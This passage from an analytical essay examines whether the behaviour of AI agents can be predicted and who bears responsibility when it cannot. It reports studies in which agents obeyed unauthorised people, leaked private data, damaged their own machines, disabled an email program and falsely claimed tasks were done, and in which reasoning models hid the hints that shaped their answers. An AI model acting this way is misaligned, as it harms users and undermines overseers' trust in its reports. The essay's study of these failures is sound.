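The preprint also reports that forecasts for reasoning models worsened most on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for forecasts of other models. One probable cause is that too few questions in the collection were hard enough to make the strongest models fail, so the assessors had few failures to learn from. This shortage would be worse with newer models. Nearly all the questions were also self-contained text. An agent on a long task encounters many of the task's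 demands only after it has started, when it opens a file or gets an unexpected reply, so nobody can rate them all in advance.

### The argument from superior skill

Better scales and more data would presumably improve these forecasts, but some writers argue that they must fail once a system is intelligent enough. The argument goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, described in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to think of whatever the character thinks of.

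*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers played much worse, so they couldn't have predicted every move. They did know that it would try to win, and probably that it would beat most opponents.

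The article uses a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, to show that these are separate kinds of knowledge. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder sooner or later. A surprising move is probably a good one that the observer missed if Deep Blue made it, but probably just a bad one if RandomBlue did.

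Yampolskiy (2019) turned the argument into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

This argument applies only to predicting every decision correctly without help. Someone who can predict nine out of ten of a chess program's moves may still lose every game because of the moves they miss. Someone with a copy of the program can predict its move by running it on the same position, at least if it doesn't choose at random, without becoming any better at chess. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. *Vingean uncertainty* also makes an exception for simple, closed domains, such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the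 best way to play.

Superior skill does not explain every surprise. The cheesecake assistant in OpenAI's white paper made a foolish purchase when it bought a plane ticket, and a person of ordinary intelligence could have considered that possibility beforehand.

The claim that a system's outcomes are predictable needs as much scrutiny as the claim that its individual moves are unpredictable. In chess, knowing that the program will win is nearly all that matters, because it can do nothing except move pieces. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's next move still knows that it won't knock over the board. An agent with a browser and a payment card has many more ways to act. As Yampolskiy observes, there are countless routes to almost any goal, and most have side effects that nobody wants. A confident forecast that the agent will complete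 its task is therefore little help in predicting what it will spend, delete or disclose along the way. A deployer can make those side effects more predictable by removing the tools that would cause them.

### The argument from computability

Another argument that prediction is limited in principle comes from the theory of computation, and it does not depend on the system being smarter than anyone. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used this result to show that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people.

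Their proof supposes that such a checker exists. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. When T stops, do something that harms people.

The new program harms people if T stops and does nothing harmful if T runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. The checker could do this for every T and every I, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

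*Rice's theorem* is a more general result about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Yampolskiy and Alfonseca et al. both rely on this theorem to argue that people cannot reliably foresee what advanced AI will do.

The proofs show that no checker can give a correct answer for every possible program, including programs designed to defeat it, when programs can use unlimited memory and time. The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" or one that works only for a restricted class of programs. Engineers already use such checkers to verify the software that schedules trains.

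Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would fall outside any restricted class because it could run any program. But an office computer can also run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still learn what it does with the programs installed on it. The fact that no method works for all programs does not settle whether somebody can learn what one particular tested agent will do.

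The paper uses the *busy beaver* as an example of a hard problem. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, but mathematicians knew the answers for machines with up to four working states when the paper appeared, and a computer-checked proof settled the five-state case in 2024.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies computability theory to neural networks. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and check the outputs, so whether the outputs meet a given requirement is decidable. This is little practical help, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text,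 has roughly 10^301 possible values.

Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop, feeding its outputs back in until the job is done, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues note that the halting problem can then return, and that limiting the number of steps removes it. They also describe a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any that break it with a harmless one. This guarantees that the filtered system satisfies the rule, but somebody still has to write a rule that correctly identifies harm.

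Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use their phones every day without any proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and they may be right. Their theorem rules out a perfect universal checker, but the companies deploying today's agents neither have nor need one. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often a shopping assistant will make an unwanted purchase.

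### What past behaviour leaves open

A more practical limit does apply to a single, well-tested system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an agent's past choices reveal about its choices under new conditions. They make the generous assumptions that the agent always picks the option it expects to work best, that it has learned the true effects of its options in its original environment, and that observers have as much data from that environment as they want.

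Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the original data, the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit the original data perfectly but make different predictions for these new patients.

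| | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, if the first model is right | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, if the second model is right | 80% | 40% |

A system that had learned the first model would give the new patients the second treatment, and a system that had learned the second model would give them the first. The two systems would have behaved identically until then, so more observations of the original patients can't reveal which model the hospital's system has learned.

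Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an option under new conditions. Roughly, this is easier when the new condition was already common in the original data. In the example, 40% of the original patients had good blood pressure anyway, which is too few to rule out either treatment. The observer can conclude only that the system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.

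Real systems don't always choose the best option by their own standards, so forecasting what they will do from past behaviour alone should usually be harder than this. The obvious remedy is to test the system on some simulated patients who take the drug. That requires someone to realise that the drug matters, and deployers are more likely than developers to know about such local conditions.

### Written reasoning as evidence

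Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer can use that reasoning, as well as past choices, to predict what they will do. If the medical system wrote that the first treatment works better when blood pressure is normal, the hospital could predict its choice. This assumes that the written reasoning determines what the system does.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

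These models date from early 2025, and the rates for newer ones may be quite different. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. An agent that has to plan a purchase over thirty steps may need to write the plan out, in which case its reasoning should reveal more. For now, an observer should give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what is missing from it. If the cheesecake assistant writes that its user will need a flight to Japan, the deployer has good reason to expect a ticket purchase and can block it. Reasoning that never mentions flights is only weak evidence that the assistant won't buy a ticket.

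Reading the reasoning also predicts an action only shortly before it happens. This can be enough to stop a purchase a few seconds beforehand, but it can't help a deployer decide in advance whether to give the assistant a payment card.

### Whether failures become more erratic

Long reasoning might at least make a system's conduct more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that when models reason for longer, the failures that remain tend to be less consistent. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. They then split each model's error into two parts:

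error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part of a system's error that stays the same from run to run, as when it always chooses the same wrong answer, and *variance* is the part that changes. Their measure of erratic failure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance divided by the total error.

For software, they compared the test results of an agent's code with a perfect result. Suppose one agent always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, while another agent passes each test half the time.

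| | Tests passed on average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test fails every time | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Each test fails half the time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

After a few runs, a deployer knows what kind of work the first agent gets wrong and can avoid assigning it that work. The second agent fails at random, so no forecaster can reliably predict which runs will fail.

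In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than that question's median were markedly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. This rules out question difficulty as an explanation. But a run that has already gone wrong may continue longer as a result, so the comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers.

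Telling a model to think for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. A deployer therefore has no reason to cut the reasoning budget, but might treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. They made fewer errors on both. A model can have high error-incoherence even if it rarely fails, and even as it improves. For example, an agent that passes a single test 90% of the time has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

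Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Averaging suits questions better than actions, because an agent can't average ten purchases. It could, however, draft ten plans and compare them before buying anything.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from 2025 models and from tasks with clear right answers and, they believe, training goals that matched what people wanted. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, consistent errors could become the main kind as the model improves. The finding suggests that forecasters will often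 find it easier to estimate how frequently an agent fails at long tasks than to predict which attempt will fail.

### Groups of agents

An agent's behavior also depends on who interacts with it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed public records of this. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a lasting memory. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and unrestricted command-line access, and could edit its own operating instructions. Each had a human owner, but other people and some of the other agents could also message it.

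For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers trying to make them misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, damaged the systems they ran on and used computing resources without limit. Some accepted false claims about who owned them. Agents also picked up unsafe practices from one another and passed on defamatory claims within their community. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

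One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. A standard test would probably have rated deleting an email as an easy task and would not have combined a missing tool, a secret and a person pressing for action.

A test of one agent on its own could have revealed some of these failures, such as an agent damaging its own machine or reporting work that it hasn't done. But a test with a single user could not have shown an agent obeying the wrong person, and a test of a single agent could not have shown an unsafe practice spreading to a second one. Even perfect knowledge of how each agent treats its owner would not cover these two kinds of behavior.

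Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how common these behaviors are. They were looking for vulnerabilities, and one clear example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. People started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction. The agents rarely planned and pursued work unprompted, even when their owners told them to act autonomously, possibly in part because of software bugs. Some attacks failed. Agents refused to help forge emails, resisted some attempts at manipulation, and in one case coordinated with each other over a suspicious request. Contact with other agents can therefore make an agent safer as well as less safe, which is another reason why testing an agent alone is a poor guide to how it will act.

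Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Six agents form 15 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting groups of three or the different orders in which agents can exchange messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the difficulty also depends on who runs the other agents. An organisation that runs them all knows their design and can build realistic stand-ins for its tests. If other organisations run some of them, it has to guess how those agents behave or arrange joint tests in a closed environment. On the open internet, an agent may meet anyone's agents, including ones that did not exist during testing, so the test results can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed.

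*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that other agents may also adapt to a system's predictions if they expect it to predict their behaviour. Suppose a buyer's agent learns to predict the lowest price that sellers' agents will accept. Once the sellers notice, they can change how their agents bargain, which makes the old data misleading. A forecaster can try to model that response, but the sellers can respond again. Agents can't adapt to a new system until somebody deploys it, so before then no record exists of how it fares among agents that have adapted to it.

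*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions its agent will meet, the more its evaluation has to rely on what the agent can do instead of what it tends to do. For example, a company may be unable to predict whether its agent will ever give customer records to a stranger's agent, but it can easily check whether its agent can open those records.

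## Whether anyone can be responsible for what could not be foreseen

A company that knows its agent can open customer records has little excuse if the agent later leaks them. If a system's behaviour surprises everyone who built, ran or used it, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for the harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is responsible for such harm when it is caused by a growing class of machines.

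### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and with this knowledge the operator takes over control of it from the manufacturer, and responsibility too. If someone burns down a house with a candle that worked normally, the fire is that person's responsibility. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to explode. Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement:

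1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in light of them.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its particular actions or control them well enough to prevent the harmful ones.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for those actions.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

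Matthias spends most of the paper on step 2 and largely takes step 4 for granted. In one of his examples, an elevator system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

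Today's agents match only part of this description. Engineers still can't simply look at a neural network's weights and tell what it has learned, a problem Matthias pointed out. But his argument also relied on machines that keep learning while in use. The weights of most language models stay fixed between releases, so a developer can test the same network its customers will run. An agent may still add to its memory or, as in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, edit its own instructions.

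Step 2 is also unclear about what a person has to predict. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that engineers can make statistical predictions, for example that 97% of elevators will run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses these because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people are often responsible for harm they could foresee only as a rate. A caterer who knows that her fish will make one guest in a hundred ill isn't excused by not knowing which one. If knowing the rate is enough, the responsibility gap includes only harms whose kind or frequency nobody could have estimated.

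Harm for which no one is responsible is also nothing new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the technician loses the vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost. Matthias worries that such cases will become common as machines take over more decisions.

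### A weapon that chooses its target

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defends step 4 and concludes that it would be wrong to use some weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try for the AI's attack.

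If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, the programmers could not predict or control what it did, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon out, as officers do when they order artillery fire knowing that shells may land off target. But Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible once the weapon really chooses its own targets.

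Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. If we later found that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

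Sparrow's case against holding the officer responsible is the weakest part of his argument. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy only means that people can't always predict what it will do, the comparison with artillery may be close enough to hold the officer responsible. His case therefore depends on the weapon "really choosing", and he admits that the nature of this choice remains somewhat mysterious. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do, an officer who knowingly sends out an unreliable weapon is in the same position as one who orders artillery fire.

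### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher looks at everyday machines and separates compensation from punishment. Victims can get compensation even if no one is to blame, for instance from an insurance fund, but punishment is harder to arrange. Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people want to punish wrongdoers in proportion to their blame, even if they say they care more about deterrence. On his account, people deserve punishment only if they were at least reckless or grossly negligent. A robot lacks the necessary mental states, and its makers' share of the blame may be far too small to match the harm. The result is a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

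Danaher accepts the reply that no injustice has occurred if nobody deserves punishment, but he still expects trouble, because people may pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. He cites an experiment in which people assigned more blame to a robot when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Manufacturers could exploit this tendency by designing robots that attract the blame, which would be especially worrying when the manufacturers deserve it themselves.

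*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the problem to agents that hire people online. On the website RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club. Krook imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, and an agent that goes beyond its instructions and hires people for errands that, unknown to them, add up to a crime. The user did not intend the crime, the workers did not know about it, and an AI system cannot have criminal intent, which leaves a gap in responsibility. There is no gap if the user asked for the crime, because the user then intended it.

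### Responsibility through an earlier choice

A common reply to these arguments is to look at earlier choices, which philosophers call *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, a deployer who gives an unpredictable agent a payment card may not control any particular purchase, but did control whether the agent got the card. This answers the argument that a machine's independence always relieves the people who built or deployed it of responsibility.

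Tracing doesn't always lead to someone who did wrong, though. Suppose a deployer tests a shopping assistant carefully and expects one unwanted purchase in 10,000 orders. She caps each purchase at $50 and promises to refund mistakes, so the expected loss is at most half a cent per order, and she bears it herself. If the assistant then makes an unwanted $50 purchase, we can trace it to her decision to deploy the assistant, but that decision was reasonable, so she owes the refund but doesn't deserve blame.

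Without the cap and the refund, the same error rate might mean that one customer in 10,000 pays $2,000 for a plane ticket. The average loss would then be 20 cents per order, but the deployer would keep the profit while her customers bore the risk, probably without knowing about it. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on its size, who bears it, and whether they agreed to it.

Tracing also requires that the person could have foreseen the harm when she made the earlier choice. Almost any harm is foreseeable if we describe it as vaguely as "something might go wrong", but no one could have foreseen that an assistant would buy a ticket to Japan on a particular Tuesday. A sensible compromise is to describe the harm just precisely enough to pick out the precaution that would have prevented it. A spending limit would have stopped the ticket or any other large purchase, so the deployer only had to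 foresee that the assistant might make a large purchase the user didn't want.

If one of the new abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot yet name causes a kind of harm that no one had imagined, tracing might make the developer responsible for it simply because it had built something it knew it didn't understand. Danaher considers a similar suggestion, that building any highly autonomous machine is reckless, and rejects it. We don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and he thinks doing so would probably be unfair if they could not reasonably have expected the machine's behaviour.

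It seems wrong to punish a developer for a particular harm it could not have foreseen. But a developer that knows it may have missed some of its model's abilities can still search for them, release the model to a few users first and keep a way to shut it down. If it takes none of these precautions, we can blame it for that, even if it could not have imagined the harm they would have prevented.

### Failing to find out

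Someone can be responsible for harm they didn't foresee if they should have known better. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle that she cannot control or precisely predict once she sends it out. She makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Its autonomy doesn't excuse her, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm.

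Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for their own ignorance, which they call *culpable ignorance*. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) contrasts two accounts. Michael Zimmerman argues that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it came from something they did earlier, knowing it was wrong. George Sher argues that people can be responsible even if they never realised they were acting wrongly, if their ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are.

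A deployer who skips the tests because he sincerely believes that AI agents never make mistakes is probably blameless on Zimmerman's account, because he never knowingly did anything wrong. A colleague who had doubts and ignored them would be to blame. Overconfident people therefore have the best excuse, which is an odd result. Sher's account avoids this result, but it may make people blameworthy for traits they did not choose. Sher's stricter standard seems fair for anyone who takes on the job of deploying agents, since checking them is part of the job.

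The duty to find out must have limits, however, because ruling out very rare failures can take hundreds of thousands of test runs without one. A deployer who does no testing is careless, but one who stops well short of that number usually isn't, unless a single failure could do enormous damage.

Even then, the deployer may not need all the runs, because she can remove the payment card, require approval or set a low spending limit. Such precautions are often easy, even when it would be very hard to find out what the agent would do. So even if nobody could have known, she may be at fault for giving the agent a power that she had no good way of checking.

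### What remains of the gap

Tracing and culpable ignorance together cover most harm that results from bad decisions. Königs asks what harm they leave uncovered. Anyone who was malicious or careless is responsible, and if everyone took proper care, the machine's autonomy doesn't seem to explain the lack of blame, since careful users of an ordinary machine would also be blameless. He doesn't rule out responsibility gaps, but he asks those who believe in them to describe behaviour that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

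One possible answer is to compare the machine with a person instead of with another machine. We would blame a human assistant who spent a customer's savings on a plane ticket, but when a carefully tested agent does it, there may be no one to blame. Johannes Himmelreich builds this comparison into his definition of a responsibility gap. Königs objects that the comparison depends on details the definition leaves out, because in some versions of the story the human assistant would be blameless too. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but companies replace workers with agents in specific jobs, where we usually know what we would expect of a person. Replacing people may therefore reduce the number of harms for which someone is to blame, even if every employer takes care, though it may also reduce the number of harms overall.

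Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include new technology. We can demand explanations, object to what a system did and correct it. This is true, but it doesn't tell us whom we can fairly blame, which is what Matthias and Sparrow were asking. Kiener argues instead, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. Many people are responsible for the harm a system causes, and the practical challenge is dealing with so many. His description fits the cheesecake assistant, whose developer, deployer and user could each have prevented the purchase, but it fits much less well when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

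Königs also doubts that the remaining gaps matter much. He thinks the two most serious concerns are that the gaps would encourage harmful behaviour and violate the rules of just war, and he argues against both. He separates blame from a moral duty to pay for damage. A company that has to pay whether or not it is to blame still has a reason to be careful.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that bothers no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. But Königs had already said that if gaps are problematic by definition, his conclusion becomes that there are no gaps. The disagreement is then about how to define "responsibility gap", and we still have to decide what we owe people harmed by a system when nobody is at fault.

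### Taking responsibility without fault

Goetze starts with an example in which a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have missed something about being parents. Goetze explains this expectation by *moral entanglement*. The parents have shaped the child so much that no one can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins.

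Goetze thinks computing professionals are in a similar position. They choose the training data and the rewards and decide when training is finished, so their intentions are part of what the system does, even when they could not have predicted its behaviour. When the system causes harm, they should therefore explain what happened, apologise, help the victims and change the system. They don't deserve blame, but they may do wrong if they refuse to respond.

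This fits how we treat careful people who cause accidents. We don't blame a truck driver who hits a child through no fault of his own, but we would be disturbed if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by. It is harder to decide how much each person owes. According to Goetze, the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. An engineer devoted to her work might then owe more than a colleague who sees it as just a job, and an investor who has never thought about the system might owe almost nothing. It would make more sense to base the duty on how much each person shaped the system and gained from it.

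Kiener (2025) defends a related idea, strict moral answerability, which means that people can owe others an explanation for harm even if they were not at fault. He also argues that people can take on responsibility that they would not otherwise have, much as they do when they make a promise. If I promise to help you move house, I owe you help that I may not have owed you before. Similarly, an engineer could declare herself answerable for a harm, and the victims would then have a right to her explanation.

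People can't become blameworthy just by agreeing in advance to take the blame. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer should agree beforehand to accept blame and punishment for whatever the army's autonomous weapons do. But blame is a response to fault, and an officer who has been careful isn't at fault just because she signed an agreement. She can agree to explain, to apologise and to help put things right. Because people may not volunteer, an organisation that wants someone to be answerable should make it a condition of the job before the system goes into use.

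### Companies as responsible agents

Sometimes no individual knows enough to be responsible, but the company as a whole does. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that a company can reach decisions of its own, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out the parallel with AI. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release an agent. Under the company's rule, they release it if the tests were adequate and the safeguards work, and they settle each of these questions by majority vote.

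| | Were the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards work? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company answers yes to both questions and releases the agent, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't, so majority support can't explain the release. List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible for such a decision if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options and controls what it does. The managers remain responsible for their own votes and for keeping the rule.

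Group responsibility helps most when knowledge is scattered. If one team has seen the agent misuse a payment card and another team gives it a card, perhaps no single person knew enough to prevent the harm. The company had all the information and failed to bring it together, which is a fault in how it is run. But a company can't bring together information that nobody in it could have found, so group responsibility doesn't resolve the truly unforeseeable cases. It also may not satisfy people who want individuals punished. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not satisfied with fines for their banks.

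### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that philosophers have treated several distinct problems as one. A *culpability gap*, which Matthias described, means that no one can fairly be blamed. A *moral accountability gap* means that people can no longer understand and explain to one another what they and their systems did. A *public accountability gap* means that citizens can't get such an explanation from public institutions, for example when a welfare office refuses a benefit and no official can say why. An *active responsibility gap* means that the people who should be preventing harm don't recognise this duty or can't carry it out.

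Unforeseeable behaviour mainly produces the culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. Organisations can do a lot to narrow the other responsibility gaps by keeping records, training staff and telling each person what to watch for. So a company could be blameless for a harm that nobody could have predicted, but still be at fault for being unable to explain it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design systems for *meaningful human control*, an idea Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and at least one person must both understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. The cheesecake assistant failed the first condition when it bought the ticket, because its user wanted to bake a cake at home. It also failed the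 second if the deployer had assigned no one to understand its purchases and answer for them.

A person can click "approve" without providing this control. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but has to rely on the label. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's purchases a day from one-line summaries is in the same position. Such people often get the blame despite having had little control. Meaningful human control would prevent this, but its two conditions are hard to measure and have to be met before the harm. If a system has been running without such control, the conditions don't determine who is responsible, although someone did decide to run it that way.

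### Making the AI system answer

If no person is responsible, the law could perhaps treat the AI system as a legal person. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. The proposal was meant to ensure compensation for damage and did not depend on robots being conscious. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

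*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea in a more flexible form, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as needed. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. An AI agent could likewise face penalties and make contracts without having the right to vote.

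Their main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies and, years later, harms someone. They compare the agent to a ship, whose owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court might seize the agent's money or stop its software from running.

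The comparison works only if the agent has something to lose. A ship is valuable and hard to replace, so its owner has a strong reason to come to court, but copying an agent's software costs almost nothing. A company could set up each of its agents as a separate legal person with $1,000 in the bank. If one of them did $1 million of damage, its victims would get a tenth of a cent for each dollar lost, and the company would keep its earlier profits. The most serious objection to electronic persons is that they could shield from liability the people best able to prevent the harm.

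Lawmakers could require each agent to hold insurance or a large deposit, and also let victims sue the people behind it, much as maritime law generally allows claims against a shipowner in addition to the ship. With both safeguards, personhood might be useful for agents whose owners are dead or untraceable, but it adds little when the deployer is known, since a court can already deal with the deployer. Krook also finds holding agents responsible for crimes unsatisfying on practical grounds. Personhood would not satisfy Sparrow either, because a program doesn't suffer when its bank account is seized.

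### A test for claims of surprise

When someone says that nobody could have foreseen what a system did, four questions help to check the claim:

1. **What was unknown?** Describe the harm just precisely enough to pick out the precaution that would have prevented it.
2. **Who didn't know?** Ask this about each party separately, and about each company as a whole.
3. **What would it have cost to find out, or to make not knowing harmless?** Compare the cost with how bad the harm could have been.
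4. **Who chose to go ahead?** Ask also whether that party or someone else bore the risk.

In the plane ticket case, the unknown was whether the assistant would make a large purchase its user didn't want. The user had no practical way to find out. The developer may have known that its model sometimes misread requests, but perhaps not that anyone would give it a payment card. The deployer knew about the card and could have tested the assistant in an afternoon or set a spending limit in a few minutes. It did neither, and its customer paid for the ticket. Most of the blame therefore belongs to the deployer, and some to the developer if it hid what it knew.

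Now suppose the deployer had tested the assistant thoroughly and set a sensible limit, but the assistant got around it in a way no expert had thought possible. The deployer would no longer deserve blame for the ticket. It would still owe the customer an explanation, and probably the fare, since it chose to run the service and profited from it. It would also have to fix the problem before letting the assistant shop again, because it could now foresee another such purchase.

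## Dividing duties among sponsors, developers, deployers and users

Before the shopping assistant could buy a plane ticket, one party funded its model, another trained the model to use a browser, and a third connected a payment card. Each had duties even though nothing had gone wrong yet. Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Asking only who must pay for a harm leaves out the duty to answer for one's decisions. A party answers for a capability when others can fairly ask it why the system has that capability, what it did to find out about it, and what stops the system from misusing it.

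### The decisions that create a capability

A sponsor makes the first decision when it funds a training run. It can't know which abilities the model will have, but it can pay in stages and make each payment depend on tests of the model so far.

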